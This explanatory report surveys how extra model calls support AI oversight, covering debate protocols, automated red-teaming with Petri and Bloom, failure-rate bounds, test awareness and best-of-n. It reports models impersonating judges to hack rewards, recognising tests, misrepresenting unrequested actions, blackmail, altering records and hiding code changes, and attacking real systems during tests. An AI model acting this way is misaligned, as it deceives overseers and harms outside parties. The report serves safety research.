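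People often disagree about a step, so one version of the method treats human judgement as partly random. If the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, model A might exclude a study as flawed and predict that 75% of people would agree. If model B objects, raters vote on whether the study is flawed, and model A wins if the share who say it is flawed is close enough to 75%. The number of votes doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how much small errors in individual judgements can change the conclusion. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, one disputed step needs about 20 million votes. A version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors checked by computer uses different constants.

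The guarantee requires model A to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, so it doesn't cover answers a model reaches in ways it can't explain. It also requires both models to predict human judgements accurately. Researchers don't yet know what happens when people are consistently wrong about some kinds of steps.

### Obfuscated arguments

A complete written argument can be very long, so the models would use less compute if they expanded only the disputed parts. But a dishonest model can then win by dividing an easy question into hard ones, so that both models know there is a mistake somewhere and neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments without anyone designing it.

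The standard example again involves primes. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and model A claims that x is itself prime. Both models can tell from a quick test that this is false. To defend the claim, model A divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor of x. One of these statements is false, but model B can't identify it without finding a factor, and some encryption is secure only because that is infeasible. Model B therefore has to guess. If there are 30 levels with two ranges at each, it would guess correctly at every level about once in a billion debates. More rounds or modestly cheaper calls would not help.

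*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second model's task. Model A (the prover) still divides the claim into smaller ones, but Model B (the estimator) only gives the probability that each is true. Model A then picks one of these probabilities and labels it too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until a person judges the last one. Model A earns a reward only if its label is correct.

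Suppose model A makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Model B gives each a 90% chance of being true. Model A has to pick one, and it will probably pick a true claim, where model B is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error falls to about one point, so model A gains very little from hiding the flaw.

The method has a cost for honest provers, because it rejects some correct arguments. An argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the condition is:

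probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means a robust argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion follows the majority, ρ is 4. A proof whose ten steps must all hold has a ρ of 10. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

The number of model calls grows in proportion to:

q × 2³ᑫ × n × d³ / η²

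Here q is the number of smaller claims at each level, n is the size of the question, d is the number of levels and η is the permitted error in the rewards. Going from two smaller claims per level to three multiplies the bound by 12. The permitted error also has to shrink as the debate gets deeper, so each new level multiplies the bound by at least ρ², or 16 in the drug example. A 13-fold price fall would therefore pay for about one more claim per level, but not for a whole extra level. The bound is an upper limit, and real debates might need far fewer calls.

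A single model is sometimes enough. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They prove that a single untrusted model can convince a checker if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the human judgements wrong. If it would hold with 1% wrong, the checker needs to sample on the order of 100 judgements. Like prover-estimator debate, this method works for robust arguments and fails when the conclusion depends on one hidden step.

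### Early experiments and the importance of the judge

In the original proposal's experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two competing models chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could see more of the image than the judge could, and this advantage mattered in later work.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise two influential studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Debaters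 that quote a hidden text usefully save the judge from searching for evidence, but this doesn't show that the judge can evaluate reasoning beyond its own ability.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Consultancy can be an easy baseline to beat. A researcher said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in one earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore used a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Training the debaters to win raised that judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points in debates about texts it could not fully see.

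In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play four games, including debate, in which one player tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. In three-round debates on one set of factual questions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, the strength of the judge and the debater made little difference.

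They then used these scores to model nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. For a final model 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the estimated chances of success were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the estimate for debate is barely better than chance.

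### One critique or several rounds?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested what each part of a debate contributes. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of the model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to quote. The table shows the gain over consultancy, measured by a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows the share of correct judgments in which the judge had checked the solution for itself in the debate.

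| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

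In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check for this pattern before they pay for debates.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases, and its score did not measurably change. The extra rounds might still be useful in training.

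The first critique seemed to help more than extra compute alone would. In a preliminary test on programming problems, two independent consultants, which used about as much compute as a debate, did not close the gap with debate. Each argued for its own solution, so the judge had more text but no independent check. Elasky and his co-authors have not yet made this comparison on the logic problems.

More discussion can also make answers worse. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a related method in which several models discuss a maths problem without a judge. In one example, more of the models switched to the wrong answer after each round. Wrong answers came with longer explanations, and the researchers suspect that these dominated the discussion.

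### Training the debaters

The main purpose of debate is to provide a reward that a model can't easily cheat, and tests of untrained debaters can miss this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

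Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The stability is probably more valuable than the two extra points, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

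A third turn, in which the model answered the critique, made no difference with the normal judge. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With the third turn, final accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched that under the normal judge with a single critique. Extra rounds can thus at least partly make up for a weak judge, but using a better judge also works.

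In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge preferred longer text. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, but this also kept honest critics from explaining subtle errors. They think models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Even with the limit, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and claimed errors that weren't there.

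In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to train the critic. It quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge, so much of this ability did not improve the judge's verdicts.

### Human judges

Human judges have done better than weak models in some debates. Carro and her co-authors tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants picked one of two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debates corrected many false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

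With AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. Using three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve group accuracy under any of the voting or discussion rules. Among human judges, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that people's errors are less alike than models', and suggests that adding a few human judges may help more than adding many AI ones, though people's time is much more expensive.

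Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge six-turn debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing designed to stick in the reader's mind. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect might be smaller in randomly chosen debates. But training a model over many thousands of debates would also select for the tactics that work.

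### Price, judge or training?

For short debates about a single answer, the judge seems to be the main limit. A 500-token critique costs half a cent to write at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. If calls were free, the developer could add rebuttals, but rebuttals did not change the verdicts that Elasky and his co-authors measured. The results depended much more on whether the judge checked the critic's claims.

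Training is also a limit, largely because a developer can only reward what the judge accepts, so debaters can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. Kenton and his co-authors were able to limit this with short critiques and carefully balanced training, but they don't know why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with the right answers. They also had maths problems with known answers to measure against, which are hard to get. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up to the study by Elasky and his co-authors, reports dropping several sets of programming and maths problems because the supplied answers were too often wrong.

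Price matters more for the training run as a whole. Debate training took more steps to reach its peak, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Suppose a developer runs a million debates. GPT-6.1 Sol writes 10,000 tokens per debate, including its private reasoning. GPT-6 Luna judges each debate by voting eight times, reading 3,000 tokens and writing 1,000 per vote. The debaters cost about 10 cents per debate and the judge about 0.6 cents, so the run costs roughly $106,000. Using Sol as the judge instead would raise the judge's cost to about 13 cents per debate and the total to $228,000. If prices fell 13-fold, the run with the better judge would cost about $18,000.

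Spending on a better judge probably helps more than spending on extra rounds, but a developer can only improve the judge so much this way. When the debaters are the most capable models available, no stronger model can judge them, and a human judge doesn't improve when tokens get cheaper.

Price could become the main limit on the much longer debates in the theory, where models write out millions of steps and the judge checks one. The experiments described here tested whether a judge benefits from criticism. They used at most a few rounds, and the judge usually read the entire exchange, so they did not test whether a judge can settle a very large question by checking a single step.

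## Can automated red-teaming find every serious failure?

Automated red-teaming uses extra model calls to look for bad behaviour, ideally before users run into it, whereas debate uses them to help a judge assess an existing answer. One model, the auditor, sets up a situation and plays every part except that of the target, the model being tested. The target responds, the auditor decides what to do next, and the exchange goes on for many turns. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Researchers look at the scores, write new scenarios or vary the old ones, and run the search again.

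### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for these audits, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Each audit starts from a seed, a short instruction about what to test. One seed described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. From that one paragraph, the auditor invents the user, writes the target's instructions and makes up the results of any tool calls. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The auditor has 30 turns by default. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages that support each score.

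Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts per target, and had three judges score every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds invite each kind of behaviour.

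Petri explores a wide range of behaviours, while its companion tool Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. In Bloom, a model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, plays them through with the target and judges the results (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. They ran three sets of 100 scenarios for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations. Designing and generating these tests took a few days.

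Nobody knows how often these models misbehave, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom on models they had instructed to show ten odd traits. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Scores also depended on the auditor, with one trait adding only about 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor and about 6 with others. A target can therefore look safe because the auditor was poor at drawing out the behaviour.

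Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. Petri's third version incorporates Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains how Bloom turns a description of a behaviour into seeds and scoring rules, which Petri then uses.

### What an audit costs

Meridian Labs says a full default run takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". Its *Running Audits* says the auditor usually uses the most tokens because it sees the whole conversation and reasons about its next action at every turn.

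At list prices, a run of all 181 seeds would cost roughly $265, or about $1.46 per audit, if GPT-6.1 Sol is used as the auditor, target and judge. This assumes 30 turns per audit. In each turn, the target writes 1,000 tokens and the auditor writes 2,000, including 1,000 of private reasoning that neither model reads again. With caching, the auditor costs about 81 cents per audit and the target 51 cents. The judge reads the finished transcript of 60,000 tokens and writes 3,000, which costs 15 cents.

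At that price, almost any developer can afford a standard run. Speed depends more on providers' rate limits, which restrict how many audits can run at once. Providers may also block outside researchers' accounts for sending too many harmful requests.

### What a clean result proves

If a model fails at a rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

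(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After 100 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The table shows how many failure-free trials it takes to lower that maximum, and what they cost at an assumed 4 cents per trial.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost | Cost after a 13-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $120 | $9 |
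| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $12,000 | $920 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $120,000 | $9,200 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $120 million | $9.2 million |

Cheaper inference helps more here than with ensembles or long debates. After a 13-fold price fall, the same budget covers 13 times as many trials, which makes the bound 13 times tighter. But a 4-cent trial is only a short exchange. At $1.46 each, 3 million audits would cost about $4.4 million, or $340,000 after the price fall.

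Even a bound of one failure per million conversations may not be low enough. A service with 10 million conversations a day could meet it and still have ten failures a day.

The judge's errors weaken the result too. If the judge recognises only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3.75/N. People also have to review false alarms. With the false alarm rate of 0.1% and the review costs assumed earlier for monitors, 3 million trials would produce 3,000 false alarms, which would cost $25,000 to review. That is more than the trials themselves would cost after a 13-fold fall in price, which is $9,200.

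The formula also requires independent trials drawn at random. Running each of Petri's 181 seeds thousands of times would show a lot about those 181 situations but little about others. If the seeds were a random sample of all possible situations, and none ever produced a failure, up to 1.7% of situations could still be dangerous. But people wrote the seeds to provoke bad behaviour, and the auditor adapts to the target's replies. Both choices make failures easier to find, but the results can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

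The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the distribution tested. Suppose a developer runs 3 million trials without a failure, but one real conversation in 10,000 is of a kind the test never generates. If the model fails in a tenth of those conversations, its overall failure rate is at least one in 100,000, ten times the bound of one in a million. Running another 3 million trials of the same test would not reveal these failures.

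### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests to predict what will happen at a much larger scale. The method relies on variation in a model's answers to the same query. A query that gets a refusal on one try might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability.

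A developer can calculate the probability that a model will produce a specific harmful text from the probabilities the model gives to each token. This takes a single pass, so the developer can measure a probability of one in 100 million without making 100 million attempts.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of n queries, p, tends to follow a simple pattern:

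−log(−log p) = c + d × log n

They estimate c and d from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the line to a larger n. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries produces a failure once in 100 million tries (10⁻⁸), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved, and under the formula it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then produce a failure once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

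The researchers tested the method using Claude models from 2024, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, this fell to 72%. Some forecasts were far off, so the average error on a log scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. The simpler model also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

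The method also worked for misaligned choices. The researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the small sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

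The method saves less computation when many different answers would count as harmful, because the developer has to sample answers instead of calculating the probability of one text. Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers per query when they tested this case, so a sample of 900 queries would take at least 90,000 calls. They suggest stopping early on queries that seem unlikely to be among the worst. In their test, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

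Forecasts can also help decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. The researchers compared a cheap model that could write many queries with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much and could write fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

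Cheaper inference would let developers run more test queries and extrapolate less. For example, a developer could forecast a million-query deployment from 13,000 queries instead of 1,000. But Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Their forecasts therefore don't cover attackers who learn from failed attempts, or users who find new uses for a model. They also tested the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, so its accuracy at billions of queries is unknown.

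### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested, the test is weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

Models are very good at recognizing standard tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every standard test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Reasoning about how the model was being overseen or scored appeared in 62% and 76% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

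A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. An unusual request might make a model suspect a test even when a real user sends it, so the model's behaviour in the test may still be representative. An implausible tool result or a badly acted user is a flaw in the simulation that developers can try to fix.

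For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made two such fixes. It rewrote many of the seeds to include more realistic detail, and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible actions. Together, the fixes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But they also made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some targets missed them. A fall in bad behaviour after a test becomes more realistic can therefore mean that the target missed the opportunity.

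In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make evaluations more realistic by using extra model calls. Before each action, the auditor drafts four versions of it. Another copy of the target model criticises each draft and the auditor revises it, for two rounds. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

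To measure the effect, they gave the target two transcripts at a time, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A target that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time.

| Target | Picked the ordinary audit | Picked the refined audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

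More compute made the audits more realistic for all four targets, but even the refined audits were far from 50%. In coding scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran each target in the software its real users use, such as Claude Code. This raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the other four targets stayed at 3% or below. Combining the two methods gave the best result for every target, with GPT-5.5 reaching 9%.

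The researchers then compared refinement with a simpler way to spend the money: giving the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and letting it explore several lines of conversation. On a subset of the seeds, Sonnet 4.6 picked the most realistic of these lines over a real transcript 18% of the time, compared with 28% for refined audits. However, the worst behaviour in the longer audits was more serious than the worst in the refined ones. Longer searches are therefore better for a developer who wants to find as many failures as possible, while refinement is better for one who suspects that the target is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

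Unrealistic tests can hide some failures and exaggerate others, so making the audits more realistic also changed which models looked dangerous. The refined audits were less blunt and developed more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm that the auditor had placed inside routine work, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 looked safer than before. In ordinary audits, it had taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator when faced with documented wrongdoing, a harsh order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The refined audits never put it in that position.

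Besides adding cost, refinement made audits drift from what the seed asked them to test, especially with GPT-5.5, where the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. It also lets a copy of the target help design the target's own test. If the model had hidden goals, that copy could warn the one being tested or steer the audit, although the researchers saw no sign of this.

### Replaying real conversations

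A developer can test a new model on messages from real users instead of inventing realistic ones. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

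Replaying conversations largely solved the problem of models recognizing tests in ordinary chat. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones.

OpenAI could also check the replays' forecasts after release. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where replays could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, replays did not clearly beat assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of the rates barely changed.

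The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the replay system and the real one, which more replays would not have corrected.

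Rare failures remain difficult to find. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires 30 million replays, which would cost $1.2 million at 4 cents each, or about $92,000 if the price fell 13-fold. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for the uneven sampling. This would require fewer replays, but developers would need to know roughly which conversations are likely to go wrong.

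Replays also contain only what people asked of an older model. If a new model can do something that no earlier one could, replaying old conversations may never prompt it to do so.

Outside researchers usually don't have private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 using recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons. WildChat is therefore useful for rough comparisons of chatbots, but it has not been shown to work for agents.

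### Judges, missing scenarios and repairs

A judge that misunderstands one kind of misbehaviour will misjudge it in every run. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. GPT-5's scores for the same transcript varied considerably, so averaging repeated scores would reduce the noise. Claude models almost never changed their scores, so averaging would help them little. Using a different judge has limited benefit because models share many errors.

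Spending more does reduce some of the judge's errors. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a judge agreed more closely with human labels when it scored one dimension per call instead of all at once. Scoring 38 dimensions separately means reading the transcript 38 times. With caching, this would cost about 34 cents in the audit priced above, compared with 12 cents for a single reading.

Missing scenarios are harder to fix by spending more, because the models that invent scenarios tend to favour certain kinds. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for politically charged questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, and Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. Using several models would widen the range of scenarios, but people still do much of the work. Anthropic says it spends most of its time on new seeds brainstorming possible behaviours and situations. It also has people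 read the resulting transcripts to check that the auditor tested what they intended.

OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that none of the company's existing tests had captured. Staff noticed the failures during limited internal use, paused access and built new tests from them. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

Finding a failure also doesn't guarantee a fix that generalizes. Anthropic reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail, but in later case studies agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf.

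Fixing the failures a test finds also makes that test unsuitable for estimating the failure rate. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 scenarios, finds 20 failures, trains the model on them and runs the same 3,000 again with no failures. The 3/N formula would put the failure rate below one in 1,000, but it no longer applies because the developer changed the model until it passed those scenarios. A fair estimate needs 3,000 new scenarios. Cheap inference makes it practical to run them, and also to generate them if a model can write scenarios that differ enough from the old ones.

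### When a test causes real harm

The most realistic way to test an agent is to give it real tools, but any failure then has real consequences. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 100,000 tasks, 3 million trials with live internet access would cause about 30 real incidents.

Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests because they had unintended internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests behind all four incidents. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's real website in four separate runs, so repeating the test, which is normally good statistical practice, repeated the attack.

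The models had been told they were in a simulation. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that they were not, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. A model's beliefs about testing can therefore cause opposite problems. It may behave unusually well because it thinks it is being tested, or act recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real.

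After the incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal tests, including tests unrelated to security. In tests run inside the company's sandbox tooling, which walls the model off from other systems, the monitors found no model that broke out to reach outside resources. They did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. The company's new classifier for blocking escape attempts also ends the task and alerts a human.

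Cutting off internet access makes tests safer but can make them less realistic. One solution is to have a model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had little information, another model mistook its results for real ones only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to what random guessing would produce.

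This kind of safety does depend on the price of inference. An agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each may need its own call to the simulator. Suppose a session has 300 tool calls, and for each one GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as the simulator, reads 20,000 cached tokens and 500 new ones and writes 500. The simulator would cost about $2.40 a session, or $240,000 for 100,000 sessions. After a 13-fold price fall, those 100,000 sessions would cost about $18,000.

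## When does picking the best of many answers make AI output safer?

Best-of-n uses extra model calls to avoid delivering bad answers, whereas red-teaming uses them to find bad answers before release. The system sends a model the same prompt n times, and the answers differ because the model generates text partly at random. A verifier scores each answer, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If the verifier can only accept or reject, the system delivers an accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all.

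Picking the best of many answers works only if at least one answer is good and the verifier picks it. Cheap inference helps a great deal with producing a good answer, but much less with picking it.

### How often n draws contain a good answer

If each answer is good with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n answers include at least one good one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is good. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being good, ten samples include a good answer 65% of the time, and 44 samples include one 99% of the time.

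*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts can raise coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 with one attempt per issue.

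Coverage rises more slowly than the formula predicts when some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten tries would have given 96% coverage. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the usual shape of the coverage curve to a tail of very hard problems. The failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with more tries, but this tail makes the average fall much more slowly.

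Some problems may be entirely beyond a model, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that no number of attempts will solve them. It is hard to tell how many such problems there are from a test with few attempts per problem. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), ten attempts per problem cannot determine coverage at a thousand attempts without further assumptions, however many problems the test includes.

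Current agents still benefit from retries, especially if they are inconsistent. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 security repairs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts for 138 tasks and on some attempts for another 44, so it solved 72.8% of tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on all four for fewer tasks (132) but on some for more (66), so it solved 79.2% at least once. Combining different agents also helped. Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226 tasks, while none solved more than 198 alone.

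In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a second attempt raised Astra's coverage of game-development tasks from 37.9% to 58.6%, but a third raised it only to 62.1%. *Bank-World* (2026) gave a Claude Opus model eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. The model fully completed 17 tasks at least once but only six in all eight attempts. A bank could not rely on such an agent without a way to tell successful attempts from failed ones.

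### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts good answers at a rate of t and bad ones at a rate of f. The first accepted answer is then good with probability:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Under this formula, the share of accepted answers that are good does not depend on how many answers the system draws. With p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, 9% of draws are good and accepted, and 4.5% are bad and accepted, so two in three accepted answers are good.

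The table shows what a user of this system receives.

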